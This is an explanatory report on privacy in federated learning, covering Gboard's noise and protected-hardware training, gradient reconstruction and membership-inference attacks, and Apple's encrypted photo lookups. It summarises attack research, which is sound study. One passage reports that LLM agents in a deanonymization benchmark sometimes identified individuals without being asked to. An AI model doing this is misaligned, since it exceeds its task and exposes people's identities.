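In the older system, which Xu and colleagues describe, a training round follows the usual recipe for federated learning: phones train copies of the current model on their owners' text, and the server averages their updates. The models consist of 2.4 to 6.4 million numbers, depending on the size of the vocabulary. Google adds three safeguards:

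1. Before sending its update, each phone clips it, which means shrinking it if it is too large.
2. Once at least 6,500 phones have reported, the server adds noise to the sum of their updates before changing the model.
3. A timer on each phone keeps it out of further rounds for two to six days.

Training a model takes hundreds or thousands of such rounds.

Clipping limits how much any one phone can affect the result. If Δ is the update, ‖Δ‖ its overall length and C the limit, the phone sends

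Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Suppose an update has only two numbers, 6 and 8. Its length is √(6² + 8²) = 10. With a limit of 5, which Google chose for British English, the phone halves both numbers and sends 3 and 4. It sends updates shorter than 5 unchanged.

The server can then add enough noise to hide any single phone's contribution. Google set the typical size of the noise at seven times the clipping limit, or 35 in this example. One phone can change a number in the sum by at most 5, which is too small to stand out from that noise. But if all 6,500 phones raise the same number by 0.05, the sum rises by 325 and the model learns from it.

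The actual algorithm, DP-FTRL, adds noise to the running total of updates across rounds. Google chose it because the best-known alternative gives strong guarantees only if the server picks phones uniformly at random. A server can't do that when phones become available only as their owners plug them in.

The noise protects people against anyone who sees the model, but in this design Google's server adds it after receiving the updates. Xu and colleagues used secure aggregation for only two of their models, US English and Spanish in Spain, and found it notably slower. For the other models, the server received each phone's update separately. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model. A later section examines this attack and others.

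### The published guarantees

Google states its guarantees in a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which is convenient for adding up privacy loss over many rounds. Its single number, ρ (rho), works like ε in that smaller means more private. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For the US English next-word model trained with secure aggregation, ρ is 0.25. With δ at 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 0.25 + 2√(0.25 × 23.03), or about 5.05. Xu and colleagues used a more exact method and got 4.49.

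| Model | Rounds | Most rounds one phone could join | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word, US English | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 |
| Ranking of suggestions, Russian | 870 | 3 | 0.32 | 5.13 |
| Ranking of suggestions, German | 1,170 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.01 |
| Next word, Portuguese in Portugal | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 |

All four models used the same amount of noise, so their guarantees differ mainly because of how often the same phone took part. Portugal had only about 830,000 eligible phones, and a server using 6,500 per round would go through all of them in about 128 rounds. In practice, some phones took part again after as few as 54 rounds.

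An ε of 4.49 means that seeing the model can multiply the odds of a guess about one phone by at most 89. A suspicion of 1% could therefore rise to about 47%. At 13.69, the odds could rise by a factor of about 880,000, so the guarantee by itself offers almost no protection. A real attacker would probably learn far less, but the Portuguese guarantee doesn't ensure that.

Unlike Apple's daily limits, each Gboard value covers an entire training run and all the data it used from a phone. The protection is measured per device, so it is weaker than the stated value for a person who types on two phones and stronger for people who share one. The guarantee also covers only one run. Google didn't count the privacy lost in tuning the training, and a user whose text helps train both a next-word model and a ranking model loses some privacy to each.

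The noise reduced quality only slightly. In five European languages, the private models predicted words 8% to 12% more accurately than the simpler models they replaced, which relied on counts of short word sequences. In US English, they roughly matched a neural network that Google had trained without differential privacy. Google then required differential privacy to launch any new Gboard language model. By 2024, it had launched more than thirty, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Learning in Practice*).

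### Public text, synthetic text and new words

Public text can reduce the need for private data. Xu and colleagues first trained each model on public web pages in its language. In a test with British English, this saved about 1,000 rounds of training on phones, and fewer rounds mean less privacy loss for the same model quality.

Web pages don't read much like text messages, so synthetic messages are an attractive substitute. *How to DP-fy Your Data* lists research on prompting public language models to write such data for on-device applications. Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that early experiments suggested large models alone could not improve typing as much as private training on users' data. Google's researchers now also want to generate synthetic data inside the protected hardware, where a model could imitate real messages more closely. The 2026 paper describes this as one of several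 uses they have only begun to explore.

A model with a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 to 30,000 words can't suggest a word outside it, so Google also has to find out which new words people type. In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage announced a method for this in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. It became the first use of the protected hardware in Gboard.

### Encrypted uploads and protected hardware

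The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors from AMD and Intel. It encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. It can also produce a signed statement of exactly which software is running, and a phone can check that statement remotely.

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out the basic design, and Daly and colleagues adapted it to train Gboard. It works in two stages. In the first, phones upload their data:

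1. A key service inside the protected hardware creates encryption keys.
2. The phone downloads a public key together with an access policy, a list of the programs that may ever process the upload.
3. The phone checks that the key comes from the expected software, and that both this software and the policy appear in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.

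Google can start the second stage days later, when the phones may be offline. A training program running in protected hardware requests the decryption keys, which the key service provides only if the program is on the list. The program then does the work that phones used to do, adds noise and releases the finished model.

This also defeats an attack that secure aggregation can't stop. A dishonest operator could put one real phone into a group with 6,499 fake ones that all send zeros, so the sum would be the real phone's update. In the new design, the approved program adds enough noise to hide one phone's update even if every other participant is fake.

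The program must also prevent Google from running the same computation repeatedly and averaging out the noise. The key service therefore keeps a record of what each program has released. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from round 200 or later, but not from an earlier round, because it would then publish a second version of the round 200 model with different noise. The record is stored in the same memory as the keys, so wiping it would also make the uploads unreadable.

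The new system reached more phones. In the older system, a Japanese model trained for 38 days on 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Most of the others never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. In the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the training used all of it.

It also improved privacy, mostly through better scheduling. Training an English model for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each requires 32.5 million contributions. With 11.8 million uploads available from the start, a program can schedule the rounds so that it uses no upload more than three times. In the older system, a phone could take part up to eight times over the same number of rounds.

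Google tested an English model from the new system on groups of 3.5 million phones. People typed about as fast and corrected suggestions about as often as they did with the existing model. Training took three weeks, down from two months. The privacy parameter ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which Daly and colleagues call a privacy budget three times smaller. Converting ρ to ε with the formula above, at the same δ, gives a smaller improvement, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

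### How far a policy can enforce a purpose

Suppose Google collects typing data to train a keyboard model, and its advertising staff later want to know who types about pregnancy. On an ordinary server, only internal rules and the law would stop them. In Google's system, their program can't get the decryption keys because it isn't on the list tied to the uploads. Google could publish a new policy that allows the program, but that policy would apply only to later uploads.

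A policy can also set limits on the approved programs. In one example from Eichner and colleagues, the first program selects some of the data and the second computes a noisy sum with an ε of at most 1. Each program may read the data only once. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the policy contains the full text of the training program, which stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58.

This is stronger than a promise, but it restricts computations, while the GDPR's purpose limitation rule concerns the purposes of processing. Google's Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones, illustrates the difference. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google studies what people record. Phones whose owners have turned on "Improve for everyone" upload some encrypted transcripts. A language model in the protected hardware sorts them into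 topics, such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only noisy totals. A batch can contain up to roughly 100,000 inputs, according to USENIX slides from a June 2026 talk.

Google can change the question it asks the language model as often as it likes without changing the policy. It might ask about the topic one week and whether the speaker sounds frustrated the next. Lagzdin and Ramage argue that this is safe because the noise hides each person whatever the question is. That addresses the concern about disclosure, but someone who agreed to help improve transcription may still object to having their mood analyzed, and the policy would not prevent it.

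Gboard's policies are stricter because they contain the training program, but Google can still load settings and some private processing code when the program runs. Outsiders can check that this code can't weaken the noise, but they can't see everything it does with a person's text. The policies also don't restrict what Google does with the finished model.

Lagzdin and Ramage give a user-level ε of 1 for the Recorder example. But Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, the technical paper on the same system, that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The guarantee therefore covers a person only if the phone's upload schedule ensures that they contribute once. If someone sends ten transcripts separately, their privacy loss could be up to ten times as large.

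### Who can check, and what they still have to trust

In Google's older system, outsiders could examine the software on a phone with considerable effort, but they couldn't verify what the server did. Now anyone can read the log, even without a participating phone. They can build the programs from the published source code and compare the results with the fingerprints in the log. Because every phone accepts only policies in the log, Google can't secretly give some phones a more permissive one.

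The log makes a bad policy visible but doesn't stop phones from accepting it. Google signs the policies to certify that they protect privacy. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but the production system they describe didn't do this. Protection therefore depends on outsiders reading the code and reporting problems, which few phone owners could do themselves.

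Several other parts of the system still require trust:

| What people must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | A flaw in the processor, or cooperation with Google, could expose the data |
| The data centre | Someone with physical access could attack the machine |
| The running programs | Their timing, message sizes or patterns of memory use could reveal information |
| Google's clock | A false time could keep keys alive after they should have expired |
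| The operator of the log | It could vouch for a policy that it never published |
| The app on the phone | It could collect or send more than Google says |

Google's researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet protect against leaks through timing and memory patterns. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats their design can withstand. They expect that combining the hardware with cryptographic methods that split data between several parties could eventually help.

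The clock matters because expiring keys limit how long Google can use an upload. In an example from Daly and colleagues, keys last 30 days. If Google spends six days collecting data, the training program has 24 days left to produce results. After that, the key service deletes the keys and nobody can read the uploads. But the protected hardware has no reliable clock and has to accept the time Google's servers give it, so outsiders can't verify the deadline.

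A failure of the new design's protection would also expose more. An attacker who defeated the new hardware could read the training data directly, while one who broke into the older server could get model updates, from which recovering text takes some work. Whether the new system is safer depends on how likely such a failure is compared with the risk that Google, or someone inside it, would have misused the updates. It is probably safer for users who mainly worry about Google itself, but this is less clear for those who worry about a government or criminal group able to attack processors.

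### Google's own principles and the European supervisors' report

In 2021, Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues at Google proposed four privacy principles for federated learning, and Daly and colleagues restated them in 2024. Users should be able to see and control how a system uses their data. Everyone who handles the data should get as little of it as possible. Published results should reveal nothing specific to one person. Outsiders should be able to verify that the system meets these requirements.

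| Principle | Training on the phone | Training in protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and control | Users can opt out but can't see what the server does | Users can still opt out, and anyone can read the permitted programs |
| Data minimisation | Only updates leave the phone | Encrypted training data leaves the phone, and Google should be unable to read it |
| Anonymisation | Google promises to add the noise | The approved program has to add the noise |
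| Verification | Difficult on the phone and impossible on the server | Possible on the server, if the hardware works |

The same 2024 paper also changed what Google means by federated learning. Under a widely used definition from 2019, each participant's raw data stays where it is, and only focused updates leave. The new definition replaces this condition with a requirement that participants control their data, which programs may use it, and how well the results protect their privacy. Gboard's new system is not federated learning under the older definition, because raw training data leaves the phone. Google still uses the name, so people who remember the original promise could easily misunderstand what their phones now send.

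In a 2025 paper, the EU and Spanish data-protection supervisors evaluate the original kind of federated learning. They say it reduces data sharing, since only parameters leave the device. They also expect it to simplify consent management, because the training data stays in an environment that its owner controls. They think a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's data, as there is no central store.

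All three advantages depend on data staying on the phone, but Google's new system creates an encrypted central store. Encryption may still keep the risk of a breach low, since a thief who copied the store could read nothing without the keys. The European authors recommend protected hardware as one safeguard. They also warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and call for a case-by-case assessment, which the new system would need too.

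Neither design limits how much text the phone uses, a point the European authors make about federated learning in general. Clipping and noise don't limit the amount either, and Daly and colleagues don't say how much text an upload contains.

### What users can decide

Gboard's privacy settings have two switches. "Personalize for you" improves recognition only for the phone's owner. "Improve for everyone" improves it for all users and appears to control federated learning. Because Google turns federated learning on by default, the setting can't establish consent under the GDPR. Unless Google asks people separately, the simpler consent that the European authors hope for is of little use here, and Google needs another legal basis, such as legitimate interest.

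Google treats voice recordings differently. Gboard may ask people who dictate to donate clips of up to 15 seconds, or 25 if the clip contains silence. It sends the clips only if the person agrees, and human reviewers may listen to them. Federated learning may use the data on the phone whether or not the person donates clips.

In 2024, Daly and colleagues set the more ambitious goal of letting users read a plain summary of every computation that used their data and choose which kinds to allow, or let an organisation they trust choose for them. The help page describes no such summary and offers no way to help train a next-word model while refusing other uses.

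The help page was also out of date in June 2026, when Google told users there that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". That was accurate for the older system. One could defend it for the new one because Google can't read what it receives, but most people would probably take it to mean that their text stays on the phone.

The same page has a button to delete learned words and data, which clears what Gboard has saved on the device. It would not delete an encrypted copy that the phone has already uploaded. Eichner and colleagues hope to let owners delete uploads before the keys expire, but the system would first need to confirm that a request came from the phone that sent the data, which would require giving phones some kind of identity.

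## Experiments that recover personal data from uploads

A model update often contains enough detail for someone to reconstruct the messages or photos it was computed from. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack. In the simplest case, a single division recovers the data.

### Recovering a record by division

Suppose a health app predicts how many sick days a person takes in a year from their age and their number of doctor's visits:

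prediction = 0.1 · age + 0.5 · visits + 1

The final 1 is the bias, which the model adds whatever the input. A phone trains the model on one record, that of a 41-year-old who saw a doctor three times and took five sick days. The model predicts 4.1 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.6 days, which is 1.6 too many. The phone then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's numbers to reduce the error. In a model this simple, with half the squared error as the measure to reduce, the entries are:

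| Number in the model | Entry in the gradient |
|---|---|
| Weight for age | 1.6 × 41 = 65.6 |
| Weight for visits | 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 |
| Bias | 1.6 |

The server receives 65.6, 4.8 and 1.6. Dividing the first two by the third gives 41 and 3, the person's exact age and number of visits. The server also has the model, so it can repeat the prediction of 6.6, subtract the error of 1.6 and learn that the person took five sick days.

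Division no longer recovers a person's data when several people's gradients are added together. Suppose a second person, aged 30 with eight visits, took nine sick days, one more than the model predicted. That person's gradient entries are −30, −8 and −1, and adding them to the first person's gives 35.6, −3.2 and 0.6. Dividing the first two sums by the third gives an age of about 59 and about −5 visits, which fits neither person.

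Larger networks have many such units, called neurons, in each layer. In a common design, a neuron responds to some inputs and contributes nothing to the gradient for the rest. If a neuron responds to only one person's record, dividing its gradient entries recovers that record, however many other people's records contribute to the sum.

Updates to keyboard models can also reveal what the phone's owner typed. A next-word model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of being typed next. The gradient entry for that word's bias is this probability, minus 1 if the owner did type the word. A word with a 3% probability therefore gets 0.03 if the owner typed something else and −0.97 if they typed it. Suliman and Leith used the signs of these entries to recover typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model. They found that neither training in small batches nor adding noise on the phone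 was an effective defence.

### Images and text from one participant's update

Most image models don't begin with a layer that allows this division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, attacked them by repeated guessing instead. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the real one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x that minimises

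‖g(x) − g‖²

where g is the gradient the phone sent and g(x) is the gradient of the guess. As the gradients converge, the guess usually comes to look like the original.

The attacker in this experiment could see one participant's raw gradient but didn't interfere with the training. For images, Zhu and colleagues used an untrained ResNet-56, a standard network that they modified to make the search easier. They recovered images of up to 64 by 64 pixels in batches of up to eight. The average squared error was below 0.03 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. They also recovered three sentences almost word for word from the gradients of BERT, a language model.

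Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, recovered recognisable photos without the modifications, from trained networks of up to 152 layers. They matched the gradient's direction and ignored its size. The attacker again only observed, and each gradient came from a single photo. Two photos of fish came out clearly, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When the gradient was an average over 100 small images, most of the recovered images were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what the originals depicted.

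Text is harder to recover by gradual adjustment, because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. *DAGER* (2024) instead tests every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite. GPT-2, one of the language models it attacks, has about 50,000 tokens. Each token has its own embedding, and the gradient of the model's first attention layer is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. The attacker checks which embeddings could be part of that mixture, then builds sentences one token at a time, using the next layer's gradient to reject wrong continuations.

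A server that only observes could use this method to recover batches of 64 short sentences from GPT-2 perfectly in one dataset. With LLaMa-2, a model of seven billion parameters, the method recovered batches of 128 with a word overlap of at least 98%. The check works only while the batch has fewer tokens than each embedding has values (768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMa-2), so larger models can leak more text.

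### Recovering data from larger sums

Two attacks from 2026 handle larger batches by subtracting the gradients of records they have already recovered. In the health example, suppose the server has learned the 41-year-old's record from another neuron. It can compute that person's gradient and subtract it from the sums of 35.6, −3.2 and 0.6. This leaves −30, −8 and −1, and dividing the first two by the third reveals the 30-year-old with eight visits.

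*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) tested how many training images an observing server could recover from one gradient uploaded by one participant. The network was untrained and had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first. From batches of 128 images, the server recovered every image drawn from one collection of small colour photos and about 95% of those from ImageNet, a large photo collection, but under 2% of handwritten digits. From batches of 256, it recovered at most 27% of the images from any dataset tested.

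The attack recovers unusual examples first, because they activate neurons that rarely respond to anything else. People whose data differ most from other people's are therefore the most exposed, and averaging protects them less than it protects a typical participant.

An attacker can recover other participants' data without running the server. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant who receives the model before and after a round. The attacker compares the two versions to get the average update, then subtracts its own contribution. It proposes sentences, checks which ones fit the remainder, and subtracts their contributions to expose more.

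The main test used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and four other participants with 32 film-review sentences each. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 in seven more, and produced no false ones. Two older attacks, DAGER and *SOMP* (2026), another method for recovering text from combined gradients, recovered no sentences exactly in any configuration tested. DAGER's
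 result is surprisingly poor given its own results on small batches, so the comparison may understate what it can do.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop this participant, who needs only the sum. Larger sums do reduce recovery, which fell to a little over 40% with 512 sentences and approached zero in the largest sums. The attack was also less reliable on long sentences. At a limit of 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. A Gboard round with at least 6,500 phones would be far larger than the main test even if each phone contributed only one sentence.

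### Servers that alter the model

The servers in these experiments ran the training as promised and analyzed the updates they received. A dishonest server can also shape the updates, because phones compute them from whatever model it sends. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested a server that adjusts the first layer's biases so that the neurons respond to chosen numbers of examples. The server set these biases using one batch of similar data from another source.

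| Data, in batches of 256 | Recovered by observing | Recovered after altering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-100) | 24.7% | 99.9% |
| Phone motion-sensor records (HARUS) | 11.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 0.5% | 100% |

Altering the model can also weaken secure aggregation, which masks each phone's update so that the server sees only the sum. The server can send one phone a model in which certain neurons respond, and send the other phones a version in which those neurons never do. The other phones then contribute zeros for those neurons, so once the masks cancel, the sum in those positions is the one phone's update. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks that get around secure aggregation by giving participants different models or magnifying one person's contribution.

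Guo and colleagues consider such attacks effective but impractical, because participants can detect the changes and refuse the model. But someone has to check the model, which phone owners can't do themselves, and a company that wanted to cheat might also write the checking software. Geiping and colleagues made images easier to recover by swapping only two rows of numbers in a model's last layer, which makes the phone train on the wrong label. They expected users to have difficulty noticing this change.

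### Where the attacks fail

Other researchers argue that demonstrations like these exaggerate the danger from a server that only observes. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacked five modern image models trained on ImageNet. They made the attacker's task easy by using one image per update and supplying its label. The attacks recovered an image with recognisable structure from only one model, Swin-T. From the others, they recovered faint traces of colour or only noise. The attacks also failed on three models that locate objects in photos when those models were trained in the normal way.

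Two versions of the same 18-layer network differed only in the order of a few operations, yet one leaked recognisable images and the other didn't. Much of the resistance came from batch normalisation, a step that rescales values using statistics of the current batch. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, had already found published attacks impractical when participants update these statistics, but they also designed a new attack that worked there, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

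Guo and colleagues found that attacks by an observing server become less effective with larger batches, higher-resolution images and better-trained models. In their analysis, the limit on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size doubles the limit. *CENSOR* (2025) tested five attacks and found that all but one succeeded only early in training. The exception could still produce high-quality images later, but Guo and colleagues point out that its method creates images similar in content to the original, not copies of it.

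Evidence is mixed on whether training locally for several steps before uploading protects participants' data. Guo and colleagues say that this by itself helps to resist attacks on images. Geiping and colleagues recovered an image even after 100 local steps, though from an untrained network and an update based on only that image. For text, several steps are not a reliable defence. DAGER still achieved a word overlap of about 95% after ten passes over a batch of 16 reviews, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered just as many sentences in all 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates they reported.

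These results are compatible if photos are much safer than text. An attacker can test every word in a vocabulary, but has to search for a photo among countless possible combinations of pixel values. Valadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to images, and exclude servers that alter the model and attackers who have learned what the data typically look like.

In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data-protection authority concluded that the models they exchanged might expose sensitive information through reconstruction attacks, and the project was not extended. The authority has since become more favourable to federated learning when a project properly assesses the risks. Evidence about reconstructing photos would not have settled whether the pilot's models exposed patient information,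 because the pilot used tables of patient data.

### What protection costs

Adding noise to the gradient is the most direct defence, and Zhu and colleagues measured its cost in an image-classification test:

| Variance of the noise | Accuracy | Attack still works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | No |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | No |

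Adding enough noise to the gradients to stop Zhu and colleagues' attack made the model nearly useless. They preferred to set the smallest entries in the gradient to zero, which stopped the attack once they removed more than about 20% of the entries. This worked against attackers who didn't adapt to it, but *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) got past this kind of defence by training a model on similar data to turn gradients back into inputs.

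In Shrikanth and colleagues' experiment, noise also stopped the participant from recovering sentences exactly. The number recovered fell from 100 to none at every noise level they tried, while clipping alone had no effect. Some information may still have leaked, because the attack accepts a sentence only if it fits the gradient closely, and even a little noise could spoil that check. An attacker who needed only fragments might still learn something.

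Noise reduces accuracy much less when the server adds it once to a sum from thousands of phones, as Google did for Gboard, but it doesn't protect people from the server itself.

Differential privacy also limits attacks not yet invented. Suppose an attacker has a million equally likely candidates for a sentence on someone's phone. At the US English Gboard model's ε of 4.49, and ignoring the small allowance δ, the attacker's chance of identifying the right sentence is at most about 0.009%. A moderately large ε can therefore rule out reconstruction when there are many candidates, but at 13.69, the value for Portuguese in Portugal, the limit is 47%.

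### Testing whether someone took part

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or knows a good deal about it, tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If a model was trained only on patients with a particular disease, a record's presence in the training data reveals that patient's diagnosis.

An attacker who suspects that a record was used in training can compute the gradient it would produce and look for signs of that gradient in the update. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a classifier trained on gradients could detect whether another participant's batch contained a specific record, or one with a certain property. The property can be unrelated to the model's task, such as whether a person in a face-recognition system wears a hat.

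Membership is harder to hide than content because the attacker has only two possibilities to tell apart. At the same ε of 4.49 that made the sentence almost impossible to guess, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a person's data was used could become 98.9% sure. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that research has found secure aggregation insufficient on its own against membership inference, which is why designers typically combine it with differential privacy.

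### From an upload to a person

An upload with no name or network address can still single out a phone if its content is unusual enough. Telling one phone from 10 million others takes about 23 bits of information, so 24 truthful answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions could be enough if yes and no are equally likely each time. With noise added at ε = 1, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits, so an observer would need at least 145 answers from the same phone.

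The observer must also know which votes come from the same phone, as the attacker in Gadotti and colleagues' emoji experiment did. The contents of raw model updates can reveal this. If two updates contain the same rare surname, street and employer, they probably come from the same phone, even if a relay removed the network address from each. Repeated updates also give the attacker more data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists leakage accumulated over several training rounds among the settings that reconstruction attacks now cover.

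Identifying the person behind an unnamed record used to require expertise, specialized algorithms and extensive manual checking. Language-model agents that can search the web now do much of this work, which affects the cost and effort considered in the legal test for anonymity. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the Netflix Prize data, film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In the version with the sparsest data, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone, and did so more often when asked.

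Removing names from text may not prevent re-identification either. Ko and colleagues found that agents could identify people from redacted conversations with AI systems by comparing details in the conversations with public information. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports the re-identification of participants in interviews that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025. Anthropic had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they work with AI.

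*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tests agents on real online profiles whose owners are known. A language model first removes direct identifiers, such as personal web addresses and social media names, but leaves employers, interests and the names of people the owner knows. An agent then searches the web for the owner. Knowing the owners makes the answers easy to check, but people with public profiles are probably easier to find than those who have published little about themselves.

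These studies used ratings, profiles and conversations rather than noisy votes or model updates. An agent could learn little about any one person from a noisy total over thousands of phones. But a sentence recovered from a raw update is ordinary text, and if it mentions a workplace, a street and a child's illness, a web search may be enough to identify the writer.

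## Apple's encrypted photo lookups and the choice of defaults

Enhanced Visual Search in Apple's Photos app lets people search their library for pictures of a landmark, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the pictures have no location attached. The worldwide list of landmarks is too big to fit on a phone, according to Apple's support page *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*. The phone therefore sends encrypted queries to Apple's servers, which look for a match without decrypting them.

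These queries serve the phone's owner and don't train a model. Apple says it uses a query only to return the search result, doesn't add it to its landmark list and doesn't store it afterwards. But the phone still sends a company something computed from private photos, and as with a noisy vote or a model update, the owner may want to know what the company could learn from it.

### From a photo to a query

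Apple described the process in October 2024 in a research post called *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem*:

1. A model on the phone checks whether part of a photo might show a landmark.
2. If so, the phone computes an embedding of that part and rounds each number in it to 8 bits, which keeps the query small.
3. Apple divides its database into shards, each containing landmarks with similar embeddings. The phone has a list of the shards' central points and picks the shard closest to its own embedding.
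4. The phone encrypts the embedding and attaches the number of the shard.
5. It sends the query through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. Phones also send decoy queries.
6. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that shard. It sends back encrypted similarity scores and the names of possible matches.
7. The phone decrypts the scores, picks the best match and labels the photo.

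In the last step, the phone also considers how popular each landmark is and any location data it has stored.

The encryption in step 4 matters because an embedding can reveal a lot about the picture it was made from. *Wally* (Asi, Boemer et al., 2024), the technical paper on Apple's search method, cites research in which embeddings revealed up to 92% of the original data.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

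Homomorphic encryption allows a server to do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the phone's photo is at (8, 3). On the server, the Eiffel Tower is at (9, 2) and the Golden Gate Bridge is at (1, 9). A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the products:

Eiffel Tower: 8 × 9 + 3 × 2 = 78

Golden Gate Bridge: 8 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 35

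The photo is more like the Eiffel Tower. To get this answer without showing the server the 8 and the 3, the phone picks a secret key, say 1,009, and adds a random multiple of it to each number. It adds 24 × 1,009 to the 8 and sends 24,224. It adds 57 × 1,009 to the 3 and sends 57,516. The server then does the same multiplications as before, but with these larger numbers:

| Landmark | The server's calculation | Result | Remainder after dividing by 1,009 |
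|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 9 × 24,224 + 2 × 57,516 | 333,048 | 78 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 × 24,224 + 9 × 57,516 | 541,868 | 35 |

The phone divides each result by its key and keeps the remainder, which is the correct score. The random multiples disappear because they are still multiples of 1,009 after the server's arithmetic. The server doesn't have the key, so it can't do the division, and its results don't show which landmark scored higher.

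This toy version would be easy to break, because anyone who guessed that the first number was 8 could subtract it from 24,224 to get a multiple of the key. Apple uses a scheme called BFV, which works with long lists of numbers and adds small random errors to them. The errors grow with each operation, and the phone can't decrypt the result if they grow too large, so the server can do only a limited amount of arithmetic. Apple says its settings provide 128-bit security, meaning an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to break the encryption, even with a future quantum computer.

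The landmark list isn't secret, which makes the calculation much faster. In Asi and colleagues' measurements, multiplying an encrypted list by an unencrypted one took 0.02 milliseconds, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for two encrypted lists.

### What the shard number gives away

The phone has to send the server the number of the shard to search, and the server can read it. Because the landmarks in a shard resemble each other, the number gives a rough idea of what is in the photo. If one shard contained mostly mosques, for example, a query for it would suggest that somebody had photographed a mosque.

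A system can avoid this by searching the whole database every time, but that is expensive. Asi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier systems, using a database of 3.2 million entries:

| Method | Main cost | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Search every shard (Tiptoe) | 17.4 MB of traffic per query | Nothing about which shard the phone needed |
| Have the phone process the whole database in advance (Pacmann) | 614 MB of storage on the phone | Nothing about which shard the phone needed |
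| Search only the nearest shards and add decoys (Wally) | Roughly 0.6 to 2.6 MB of traffic per query | A noisy count of the queries to each shard |

The decoys make a single real query hard to detect. Suppose 500,000 phones each send one real query in the same batch, the database has 250 shards, and there are 1.5 decoys per real query, a ratio within the range Asi and colleagues report. Each shard then receives about 3,000 decoys. That number typically varies by about 400 from batch to batch under the paper's method of drawing random numbers, so one extra query to the mosque shard doesn't stand out.

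In this example, about nine in ten phones would send no decoys in a given batch, and the rest would send about 14 each. Apple tells users that their device sends fake requests alongside the real one, so the version on people's phones may spread decoys more evenly. Either way, a phone relies mostly on other phones' decoys to hide its query. Some people may run altered software that sends none, and Asi and colleagues calculate that tolerating 10% of such phones would require each of the other phones to send 11% more decoys.

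For Enhanced Visual Search, Apple gives an ε of 0.8 and a δ of 10⁻⁶ for each user's photo library. Suppose someone who can see every query reaching Apple's servers thinks there is a 1% chance that a person's library contains a certain kind of landmark. Leaving δ aside, the queries could raise that estimate to at most 2.2%. An initial estimate of 50% could rise to at most 69%. This is much stronger protection than the ε of 4 that Apple published for emoji. But δ is fairly large for a system with so many users. If 100 million libraries took part, a δ of one in a million could, in the worst case, leave about 100 of them outside the ε limit.

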